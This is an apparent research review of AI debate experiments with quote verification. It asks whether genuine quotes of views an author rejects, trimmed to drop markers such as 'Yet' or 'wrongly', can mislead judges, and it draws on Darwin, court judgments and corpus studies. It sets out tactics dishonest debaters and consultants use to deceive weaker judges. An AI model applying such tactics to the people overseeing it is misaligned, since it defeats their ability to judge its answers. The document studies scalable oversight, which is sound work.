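# Whether judges in quote-verified debate are misled by quotes of views the author rejects

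## How debate with verified quotes works

A judge who has not read an essay may be unable to tell that the author goes on to refute a sentence quoted from it. Suppose the essay reads: "Critics say that rent control empties a city of flats. Yet this is wrong, and the vacancy figures show why." Someone who wants the judge to think that the author opposes rent control can quote only "rent control empties a city of flats", and software that searches the essay will find those words there.

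The problem can arise in some AI experiments on debate. Two debaters, who may be people or language models, read a source text and defend opposing answers to a question about it. A judge who has not read the text then picks an answer. The debaters may support their case with quotes. A program checks each quote word for word against the source text, and a quote that matches is called a verified quote.

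### Why researchers study debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers commonly train a system by having people rate its answers, but this fails when the answers are too hard for the raters to judge. In debate, two copies of a system argue before a human judge, and training rewards each copy only for winning. If one copy recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then weigh the passport problem without having thought of it first.

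Irving and colleagues give a theoretical argument for optimism about debate. They model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as its input grows. If one system offers an argument x for its answer to a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument passes the judge's check. These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument passes the check whatever the reply. With polynomially many turns and perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a cap on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Whether debate works with real judges and real systems depends on what they call their central claim, that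 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment.

They also foresaw questions about material too large to show a judge, such as a huge image or the whole internet. The debaters would reveal small parts of it, on the condition that a revealed part "cannot be a lie". They tested a small version of this, in which two agents took turns uncovering single pixels of a handwritten digit for a classifier that was given nothing else. With six pixels shown, competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not forge them, and verified quotes apply the same constraint to text.

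### One debate from start to finish

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran debates between people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. One published transcript is about "The Cool War", a story of rival spies. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The experimenters assign the sides, so the "honest" debater is the one given the correct answer and the "dishonest" debater is the one given the other.

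The judge begins at 50% for each answer. Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. The honest debater quotes a late scene in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quotes Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is genuine, comes from the right speaker, and fits answer B very well. The judge moves to 70% for B.

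After the openings, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. The judge asks the dishonest debater for the whole passage around the sale, does not get it, and asks again. By then the judge has moved to 60% for A. In the third round, the honest debater quotes a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater objects that the passage the judge requested is over the quote limit but supplies part of it, including Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge moves to 99% for A and ends the debate.

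This judge got to see the surrounding lines only by asking repeatedly. Michael and colleagues hand-picked the transcript because it was interesting, so it isn't evidence of how often judges persist like this.

The rules make context expensive. Each debater has 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 may be quotes. The stories average 27,700 characters, so one round can reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. The judge decides when to stop and receives the score

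S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty, a judge could keep going until the debaters had read out the entire story. The penalty is mild: a judge who is 90% sure still gains from another round that would bring the figure to 92%. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer. One feature of the judge's screen helps with context, since it lists the quotes in the order in which they occur in the story. The judge can therefore see that one quote comes long after another.

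Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Each debate lasts three rounds, and the two debaters write at the same time in every round. Each debater can write at most 150 words per round, including quotes, so a whole debate has at most 900 words. Debaters are instructed to present their case in the first round, criticize their opponent's in the second and give a rebuttal in the third. In the basic version, the judge reads the finished transcript and cannot ask for anything. In an interactive version, the judge can comment between rounds.

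Experiments differ in how much of the source text the judge can see. In earlier one-turn and two-turn debates by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, the judge could skim the passage for 90 seconds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a stricter setup in which the judge sees only what the debaters quote. In both cases, the restricted access stands in for the gap between people and very capable systems. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe a judge restricted in this way as "artificially" limited, because the real gap is likely to include reasoning skill as well as access to a document.

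### Consultancy, the comparison

Researchers use consultancy, which has no opposing debater, to find out what that debater contributes. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. The consultant gets twice a debater's allowance, so the judge can receive as much argument and evidence per round as in a debate. In Michael and colleagues, the consultant's limit is 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 quoted characters. In Khan and colleagues, it is 300 words a round.

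Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that method teaches a model to sound right. A consultant defending the wrong answer deliberately tries to sound right. On the "Cool War" question, a human consultant defending answer B used the same line about disturbances near the United States, no opponent was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge got the question wrong. In both studies, human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, by about ten percentage points. Kenton and colleagues point out that this margin makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat.

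### The quote check

Khan and colleagues check quotes with a plain string match. The debater puts tags around each quote. A program converts the quote and the story to lower case, strips the punctuation from both, and looks for the quote in the story as one unbroken run of text. It then replaces the debater's tags with new ones that mark the quote as "verified" if it was found and "unverified" if it was not. Words in quotation marks but without tags are not checked and count as unverified. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

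The prompt for a model judge explains these labels and ends with a reminder not to trust unverified quotes. Khan and colleagues had to revise that wording because, under their first prompts, the judge accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. With the stricter prompt, relabelling a debater's real quotes as unverified weakened that debater's case.

Without the check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who has never seen the real story could not object. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

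### QuALITY, the usual source of texts

Most of these experiments draw their questions from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options.

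Two groups of readers then tested the questions. In the first group, five people per question saw the question and options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 more seconds to choose. A question counts as hard if most of them got it wrong. In the second group, three or five people per question had no time limit. Their majority vote confirmed the correct answer and removed questions they found ambiguous. They also picked the most tempting wrong option, called the best "distractor". Debate experiments need only two answers, so Michael et al. and Khan et al. pair the correct one with this distractor. The "best" label is rough, because the untimed readers did not agree much about which option was most tempting. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

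Of the 381 texts, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction and mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 30 are other non-fiction. Non-fiction makes up a quarter of both the texts and the questions, but only 18% of the hard questions.

The main debate experiments exclude even that share. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both use only hard questions about the Gutenberg stories, because a judge cannot guess the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge. Both also exclude questions that readers thought a sentence or two of context could settle. Khan and colleagues used *Slate* questions only to train their human judges, for which they chose easy ones, and to test a debater model that could not process a full story.

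This is a sensible way to keep the judge ignorant, but it makes the effect of refuted views harder to study. A typical question about a *Slate* article in QuALITY asks why the author tells a story about his vehicle. The correct answer is that he is making a point about what most affects the economy, so the reader has to follow his argument to answer. Science fiction stories have characters who lie and narrators who are mistaken, but their authors seldom set out an opponent's view and then rebut it.

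### What a match certifies

A successful match shows that the words occur in the source text in that order, but not who says them. In one debate that Khan and colleagues reproduce, the question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. The dishonest debater uses a verified quote about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists and credits it to Paul, but the narrator says the line. The honest debater points this out twice but never quotes Paul's reply, which comes directly afterwards with his name attached and would prove it. The judge complains that nothing verified shows who is speaking, then leans towards the wrong answer at 55%, partly because the line is "already fully highlighted as a quote".

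A match also does not show whether the author agrees with the quoted words. Debaters choose where a quote begins and ends. They cannot delete a "not" from the middle of a sentence, because the match would fail, but they can start the quote just after "it is not true that". Because the check strips punctuation, a sentence that the author wrote as a sceptical question will also match the same words presented as a statement. The program sometimes cut quotes short itself. When a model exceeded its word limit and the program had no acceptable draft to use instead, it truncated the argument and closed any open quote so that the fragment could still be checked.

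Finally, the check covers only the quoted words. In the rent control essay, the judge does not see "Yet this is wrong" unless a debater uses part of a small quote allowance to include it. The seven words before it are a rejected-view quote, meaning a verified quote that states a view the author argues against. The quote meets the condition in Irving and colleagues that revealed material cannot be a lie, at least in the sense that nobody forged it, but it still points the judge to the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues, the judge's prompt does not warn about such quotes. The debaters' prompt lists exposing an opponent's misleading quotes as a way to earn points, so in the basic version of the debate the judge sees the missing context only if the honest debater supplies it.

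## Stating a view and endorsing it

Writers often state views they do not hold. They may be reporting what someone else believes or raising an objection they are about to answer. An author endorses a view only if the author stands behind it in the text as a whole, so no one can tell from the quoted words alone whether the author rejects the view.

Linguists have studied this distinction, mostly within single sentences. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, define author belief as the author's degree of commitment to the truth of an event in the text. In their example, a reporter writes that a company, Trurit Inc., said it was phasing out some old routers. The reporter vouches that the company said this but takes no position on whether it is true, although the company presents it as true. Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance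 Detection*, also consider denial. They trained a model on clauses to tell what an author, or a person the author cites, asserts, denies or only half suggests, and ran it on American political books.

Judging whether an author endorses a statement takes more context than a single clause. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives a useful test for whether a source supports a statement. It takes some set P of parts of the source and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P", the statement holds. The answer depends on what P includes. A reader may agree when P is one sentence from the middle of an essay but refuse when P is the whole essay. To test for endorsement, P has to be the whole source text. The wording also has to be a little stricter, so that the reader is asked whether the author holds the statement to be true. Plenty of people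 would agree that "according to" a newspaper the routers are going, even when the newspaper only reported what the company said.

### Darwin on the eye

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin discusses organs so intricate that readers may doubt natural selection could have made them. He writes that to suppose the eye could have been "formed by natural selection, seems, I freely confess ...". In the next sentence, which begins with "Yet", he starts to argue that the eye could have formed this way.

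Darwin replies with a conditional argument that has three premises. The first is that a series of eyes can be shown to exist, from complex to very simple, each useful to its owner. The second is that eyes vary slightly and offspring inherit the variations, which he says is certainly the case. The third is that some of these variations help an animal when its conditions of life change. If all three are true, he argues, the difficulty of believing that natural selection formed the eye is hardly real.

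The sentence about absurdity has 322 characters, but Michael and colleagues allow only 250 characters of quotes per turn. The 14 words quoted above take up 91 characters. They don't mention the eye, and an unbroken quote from "eye" to "degree" would take up 301. However, a debater may use several quotes in a turn, and "To suppose that the eye" adds only 23 characters. The two quotes total 114 characters, and both match Darwin's text.

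Suppose the question is whether the author thinks that natural selection could have produced the eye. The correct answer is yes. A judge who has only the fragments would probably say no, since Darwin speaks in the first person and uses the word "confess". People have quoted the sentence in print as if Darwin's answer were no. TalkOrigins' *Claim CA113.1*, an entry in a collection of replies to creationist arguments, addresses the claim that Darwin here acknowledged the inadequacy of evolution, which it traces to a 1996 book by Scott Huse.

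Darwin endorses every word of the sentence. The idea does seem absurd to him, and in his reply he doesn't retract that impression but denies that it counts for much against the theory. He rejects the view that natural selection could not have formed the eye, and a reader gets that view from the quote only by inferring "is false" from "seems absurd". A debater can encourage this inference by starting the quote at "absurd", which leaves out "seems". The same quote can be a rejected-view quote for one question and fair evidence for another, such as whether Darwin found the idea hard to picture.

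Asking who is speaking doesn't help here, because the speaker is Darwin.

The distance to the reply also depends on the edition. Darwin Online's word-by-word comparison shows that from 1861 Darwin dropped "Yet" and inserted a sentence before the reply. In it he recalls that people once rejected the idea that the world turns round because it went against common sense, and adds that popular opinion can never be trusted in science. The sentence is itself a hint that he is about to disagree with common sense, but it takes up about 235 characters, nearly a whole turn's quote allowance. From 1866 he also cut the word "possible". TalkOrigins includes "possible" in the quote but dates it 1872, so the quote would fail a word-for-word check against the 1872 edition only because of that word.

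### Where the rejection marker lies

A rejection marker is any wording that shows the author does not hold the stated view. An author who rejects the same seven-word claim about rent control can put the marker close to the claim or far from it.

| Where the marker lies | How the essay might run |
|---|---|
| Inside the sentence | Landlords wrongly claim that *rent control empties a city of flats*. |
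| Next to the sentence | Surely *rent control empties a city of flats*. But the number of flats has grown. |
| Far away | *Rent control empties a city of flats*. (Four pages later:) The case I have just set out fails, because the number of flats has grown. |
| Nowhere explicit | *Rent control empties a city of flats*. That must be why so many tenants are living in them. |

When the marker is inside the sentence, it usually involves what linguists call attribution, the link between a statement and the person it belongs to. Pareti, in *PARC 3.0*, divides an attribution into a source (the landlords), a cue (the word "claim") and the content. Pareti's corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles contains 19,712 attributions. Their cues include 527 different verbs, 40% of which serve as a cue only once. In 8% of attributions, the cue is not a verb but an expression such as "according to" or "reportedly".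 A program that looked for a fixed list of reporting verbs would therefore miss many attributions.

A reader can know whose view a passage states without knowing whether the author shares it. The choice of verb can help. In *The Independent Encoding of Attribution Relations*, Pareti calls the writer's position on the content "authorial stance". A writer who uses "admit" or "realise" implies that the content is true, one who uses "lie" or "joke" implies that it isn't, and one who uses "say" or "claim" stays more neutral. Two expert annotators labelled authorial stance in 14 articles, and their agreement was only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the table, the word "wrongly" shows that the author rejects the view, and "landlords claim" would be a weak sign of this by itself.

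A clause can also present a belief as foolish without attributing it to anyone. Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues (2006), in *Attribution and its annotation in the Penn Discourse TreeBank*, cite a sentence that begins "It is silly libel on our teachers to think" and continues with the idea that they would teach better for a few thousand dollars more. Everything after "think" could stand as its own sentence, so a debater who began the quote there would make the writer seem to advocate higher pay. Similarly, in "I don't think it's a main consideration", the "don't" reverses the clause that follows, and Prasad and colleagues label such cases separately. *eRST* (2024), a later scheme for marking how the parts of a text relate, also distinguishes positive from negative attribution.

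In argumentative writing, the words that show an author rejects a view are typically next to the sentence stating it. Peldszus and Stede (2015), in *Towards Detecting Counter-considerations in Text*, studied objections that authors raise against themselves. They labelled each segment, roughly a clause, in two sets of German texts as either the proponent's, meaning the author's own side, or that of an opponent whose role the author briefly takes. Opponent segments made up 21.7% of 112 short essays and 8.3% of 124 newspaper columns for or against some proposal. The columns are the better guide to ordinary writing, because the researchers had encouraged the essay writers to include objections. Nearly two thirds of the columns contained at least one objection, so a debater looking for one to quote from such a column will usually find it.

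The best clue that a segment gave the opponent's view was the word *aber* ("but") in the next segment, which a debater would leave out. Searching for "but" is still a poor way to find objections, because the columns contain 195 uses of *aber* and the similar word *doch* but only 105 objections, counting a run of neighbouring segments as one. Some clues are in the objection itself, such as *natürlich* ("of course"). Seeing "of course" at the start of a quote can warn a judge, but a debater can leave it out by beginning the quote one word later.

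The 8.3% figure probably understates how much of a column a dishonest debater could use. Peldszus and Stede assign a segment to the author if it contains both an objection and its dismissal. One column has a sentence that begins "Not convincing at all is the argument that" and then states the argument. The whole sentence gives the author's position, but a debater could quote only the argument.

The marker can also be further off. In the columns, Peldszus and Stede found 37 runs of two to six consecutive opponent segments, most of them with two. Many came at the start of a column, where the journalist described the other side at length, sometimes with supposed evidence, before switching to the journalist's own view. If a debater quotes from the middle of a long run, showing the judge one segment on either side adds more of the opponent's case but no marker. Even in the short essays, which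 average five segments, Peldszus and Stede (2016), in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, found that 44% of the supporting and attacking links joined segments that were not neighbours.

Reported speech can stretch in the same way. In Pareti's newspaper corpus, 1,727 attributions run over more than one sentence, and the longest covers 27. A reader who starts near the end of such a passage may see no sign of the speaker. German writers can use the subjunctive to show that they are still reporting, but English has no such marking. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) describes a corpus built to test the suspicion that readers of a full text get confused too, since a sentence after reported speech might continue the speaker's thought or return to the author's. The corpus has 512 short Czech passages, each labeled by five annotators.

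In a scientific paper, a lot of text can separate a hypothesis from the conclusion about it, because the hypothesis belongs in the introduction and the conclusion comes after the results. In 1881 the physicist Albert Michelson reported an attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists then thought light travelled. Early in the paper he writes that, "assuming" the ether is at rest, the time light takes between two points on Earth "would depend on the direction in which it travels". Pages later, after describing the apparatus and the measurements, he concludes that the hypothesis of a stationary ether is wrong. A debater could quote the prediction without the assumption at the start of the sentence, and it would read as a finding.

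Sometimes an author presents a view without ever saying that they reject it. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that poor Irish families sell their children as food, and the narrator never withdraws the suggestion. Readers infer Swift's position from how monstrous the plan is and from the sensible reforms that the narrator lists but refuses to consider. A proof by contradiction also presents a view its author rejects, but without irony. A proof that there is no largest prime number may begin "Let *p* be the largest prime", and each line from there to the contradiction reads like a plain assertion. A judge would need to see the end of the proof, or know how such proofs work, to recognize that the mathematician rejects the assumption.

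### Rejected views in court judgments

Courts have to set out positions that they go on to reject, so their judgments contain many quotable statements of rejected views. In the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a company wanted to patent a system that uses an artificial neural network to recommend music and other media files. The law excludes "programs for computers" from patents, but only when the claim is to a program "as such". The company argued that "computer" here means a conventional digital computer. The court's press summary states this argument and attributes it to the company in the same sentence with the words "as the applicant argued". It then explains that this reading would tie the law to one currently common technology.

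The patent office argued that the change of approach under discussion would overturn the settled British way of assessing whether an invention is inventive enough. In the summary, two sentences of explanation separate this argument from the court's disagreement, so a quote of the argument and the next sentence would still omit the rejection.

The Court of Appeal's decision is harder to classify. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, a legal commentary on the case, the court held that the network's weights and biases are a computer program and that the invention made no technical contribution beyond what already existed, and it restored the patent office's refusal. The Supreme Court agreed that the network is a program but allowed the company's appeal, because running the network requires hardware, and that was enough to take the patent claim outside the exclusion. The Supreme Court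 therefore endorsed part of the lower court's reasoning and rejected part of it, so anyone labelling the text has to label each statement separately.

That appeal was unanimous, but other judgments include a dissent alongside the majority's opinion. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains. The published decision also contains Justice Harlan's dissent, in which he called the constitution "color-blind". Someone could quote this word for word to suggest that the court struck segregation down. The marker is the heading that names Harlan as dissenting, and it may be many pages from the quoted line.

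Researchers who label the sentences of court judgments have also met this problem. *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019) has a label for a lower court's ruling, but uses a single label, "argument", for both the court's discussion of the law and its weighing of the parties' arguments. *Rhetorical Role Labeling of Legal Documents using Transformers and Graph Neural Networks* (2023) separates each party's arguments from the court's own analysis, and precedents the court relied on from those it only discussed. *LegalSeg* (2025) also separates the parties' arguments from the court's analysis, and *HKJudge* (2026) has a label for earlier rulings in the same case that a judge restates on appeal. These labels are good for finding passages that may state a rejected view, but they cannot identify one on their own, because a court often accepts one party's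 argument.

### Other ways a quote can mislead

The quote check stops fabricated quotes, but it lets through quotes of views the author rejects, as well as several other kinds of misleading quote that have little to do with endorsement.

Cutting a quote mid-sentence can produce a quote of a view the author rejects, as in the teachers' pay example, but it can also distort a view the author holds. In one short essay in the University of Potsdam's *Argumentative Microtext Corpus*, the author opposes insurance cover for complementary medicine unless someone has concretely proven its effect. If a debater stops before "unless", the author seems to oppose cover under any circumstances. This overstates the author's opposition but still puts the author on the correct side. Requiring debaters to quote complete sentences would prevent this distortion and preserve any markers of rejection inside the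 sentence, but debaters could still leave out a "Yet" at the start of the next one.

One-sided selection uses statements that the author endorses. For example, the Supreme Court held that a neural network is a program for a computer, and a debater could quote only that holding to suggest that the company lost its appeal. The debate judge would then draw a false conclusion from an accurate account of part of the court's view. Quoting more of the court's reasoning would correct the error. With a rejected-view quote, the debater presents a view the author opposes as the author's own.

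In Michael and colleagues' debate about the story "Cool War", Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States misled the judge for a while about his motive. The story's author neither endorses nor rejects the line, since the author is not arguing about foreign policy. The judge instead needs to know whether Pashkov is being honest with the Cubans. Learning to spot lying characters would not teach a judge to spot an essayist's concessions, so results from stories may carry over poorly to argumentative texts.

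### Hard cases

Partial concessions are probably the most common difficulty. In the essay on complementary medicine, the author grants that patients often report relief after such treatments but rejects the conclusion that insurers should pay. If a debater quotes the concession to show that the author favours insurance cover, the quote supports a view the author rejects without stating that view, so it counts as one-sided selection under the definition used here.

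Peldszus and Stede's opponent label does not directly identify rejected views. It covers objections that the author refutes and also those the author leaves standing because other reasons outweigh them. In the short essays, Peldszus and Stede counted 108 attacks by the opponent and only 63 by the proponent, so authors often did not answer an objection directly, and they may believe some of the objections they left unanswered.

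A neutral report neither endorses nor rejects the view it describes. The journalist who passes on Trurit's statement has not argued against it, so a quote about the routers does not count as a quote of a view the author rejects, even if a debater presents it as the journalist's own view. A question about this case would need to offer "the author takes no position" as an answer, because neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct.

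Authors can also change their minds. Pareti points out that "John thought it was a good idea" reports John's belief at some past time, and that John may have dropped it since. An essayist can write about a former self in the same way, as in "For years I thought that rent control empties a city of flats." If the essayist then explains why they gave up that belief, the quote counts as a rejected-view quote, even though the belief was once their own. Published diaries are harder to classify because an entry from March may assert what an entry from June denies, with no sign that the writer noticed. A question about the diarist's view then has a correct answer only if the question names a date.

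When a text has several authors, the question writer has to specify whose view the question is about. Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt wrote the judgment in the patent case and the other three justices agreed with it, so "the court" has a single position. The court's holding in *Plessy* is also clear, because the majority's opinion decides the case. But if most of the judges agree on the outcome and no majority agrees on the reasons, a question about the court's reasoning has no correct answer, though a question about the outcome does.

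The same goes for any text that careful readers still disagree about after reading all of it, as sometimes happens with irony. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a text is of this kind, because the readers may have read it badly. On the short essays, untrained annotators reached an agreement of only 0.52 on whether a segment belonged to the author's side or the opponent's, while Peldszus and Stede report perfect agreement among experts. On the newspaper columns, two experts reached 0.74. Much of the disagreement over the essays therefore came from the readers, and training could remove it. The experts' disagreement over the columns is more likely to come partly from passages where the author's position is unclear.

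## What debates between people on long stories found

A New York University group ran three experiments in which people argued over science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset before human judges. None of the experiments examined quotes of views the author rejects, which are rare in science fiction. They did measure how much judges relied on quotes, and the last one includes transcripts in which genuine quotes mislead.

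### One round of arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to read a passage and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters. Writers supported each argument with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters, which they highlighted in the passage, so every quote was genuine. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they won over to a correct answer and 50 cents for each judge won over to a wrong one.

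The 194 judges were online crowd workers. They had 90 seconds with the passage, which was typically about 5,000 words long, and then 30 more seconds to choose an answer. Clicking a quote scrolled the passage to it and highlighted it, so a judge who doubted a quote could read the sentences around it. Judges saw the passage alone, with both sides' quotes, or with both sides' quotes and arguments.

Quotes helped the judges, but adding arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried readers and readers who knew the whole passage. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments.

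Judges did better with the quotes than without them, which is somewhat reassuring because half of the arguments supported wrong answers. But the clickable quotes also showed judges where to look in the text. Someone with 90 seconds to read 5,000 words gains a lot from that, whatever the quotes seem to prove. This design can't separate that benefit from the quotes' value as evidence.

Judges also chose an answer more often when it had more quotes, by 4.2 percentage points per additional quote when they saw arguments and by 2.8 points when they didn't. Parrish and colleagues measured this against how often judges with only the passage chose the same answer, which accounts for the possibility that plausible answers attract more quotes. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the quotes, since a writer may find three good ones more easily for an answer that the text supports. If the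 extra quotes caused the increase, going from one to three would make judges who see arguments choose an answer about 8 points more often, whether it is right or wrong.

Many judges distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they ignored them from the start or gave up on them after finding them misleading. Parrish and colleagues suggest that a convincing but false explanation may push judges to rely only on the quotes, since those are grounded in the passage. Relying on quotes protects judges well against invented claims but poorly against a real sentence that gives the wrong impression.

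In one published example, a writer draws the wrong conclusion from a real sentence. The question is what shows that Si Pond, a retiring space pilot, is humble. The wrong answer is his behaviour when he receives a gold watch. The writer defending it quotes the narrator's remark that Pond "would have preferred something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", and takes this to mean that Pond doesn't care about prestige. It sounds more like Pond wanted a better present, and a judge can see that from the quote itself. A judge can't spot the problem this way when a debater quotes a view the author rejects and cuts the words that show the rejection.

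### A second round of arguments

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added replies because real debates have them. They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, and these writers could add more quotes. The judges were the top 16 scorers of 32 people in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, could again click on a quote to see it in the story, and judged once after the first arguments and once after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, judges saw the quotes without the arguments.

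Judges could also abstain. The bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure in one part of the experiment and less than 75% sure in the other.

| Abstaining pays below | Shown with the passage | Round | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotes | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 60% | Quotes | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Quotes and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
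| 60% | Quotes and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Quotes | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| 75% | Quotes | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Quotes and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| 75% | Quotes and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

With the weaker incentive to abstain, the error rate was about three percentage points higher for judges who read arguments than for judges who saw only quotes, and counter-arguments did not lower it. Judges who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong. With the stronger incentive, the gap disappeared. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

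Weak replies probably don't explain this. When Parrish and colleagues rated the writing for four randomly chosen passages, the counter-arguments for correct answers scored highest, at 7.9 out of 10, and 90% of them clearly responded to the opposing argument.

The study's one remark about context came from the same reading of the texts. When one answer was plainly false, writers defending the correct answer tended to rely on facts and key quotes, while those defending the false one varied more, "sometimes being misleading by taking facts out of context or by lying". Parrish and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and taking facts out of context includes much more than quoting a view that the author rejects. In the example they print, the question is what an alien ship mainly wants. One writer quotes the ship's plea that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged,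 and argues that this is typical of bounty hunters. The reply quotes the ship again: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

Parrish and colleagues add that the wrong side is at a strong disadvantage when one answer is plainly false, and that the sides are more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood. Questions about an essayist's opinion may not fit this pattern. Even when one answer is plainly false, the wrong side can have an excellent quote, because the essay may explicitly state that answer as a view the essayist rejects.

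### Longer debates without the passage

Michael and colleagues were the first of the group to find that debate helped. Their judges, who saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their experiment succeeded when earlier ones had not. A debater who might always face another round has more reason to avoid claims that the opponent can refute. Their judges could also ask for clarification, and couldn't skim the story instead. These explanations are reasonable, but the new experiment made all of these changes at once, so nobody knows which mattered.

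Michael and colleagues also compared different things: two debaters with one consultant, where the earlier experiments had compared quotes plus arguments with quotes alone. None of their judges saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, so much of the ten-point gain could come from having an opponent who picks some of the quotes, rather than from the debaters' arguments about them.

Seeing more genuine text evidently does not protect a judge when one dishonest person selects all of it. Human consultants showed the judge more of the story than pairs of debaters did, 5.8% on average against 3.5%, but judges were less accurate with consultants. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time. If about half of the 96 consultancies were dishonest, those cases account for roughly 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts.

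The consultant's skill seems to matter too. Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a consultant. It was much worse than human consultants at making a false answer convincing, and deceived judges only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer. It used an average of 169 characters of new quotes per round, while human consultants used 402.

### Why judges got debates wrong

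Michael and colleagues tagged the reasons for the judge's mistake in every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong. A single debate could get several tags. The study reports percentages, but the samples are small, since 16% of 154 debates is only about 25. The counts in brackets assume that judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, which fits the published percentages.

| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
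|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Honest side did not respond to the other side | 21% (5) | 0% (0) |
| Judge misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
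| The question itself was faulty | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Honest side said something false and was caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |

The rarer tags, such as those for confusing debates or verdicts that depended on fine differences of meaning, each apply to one to three debates.

Michael and colleagues find the top row encouraging, because more skilled honest debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but they accept that dishonest debaters would improve too. With 11 cases out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 28% to 65%, and tagging a few debates differently would change the order of the rows.

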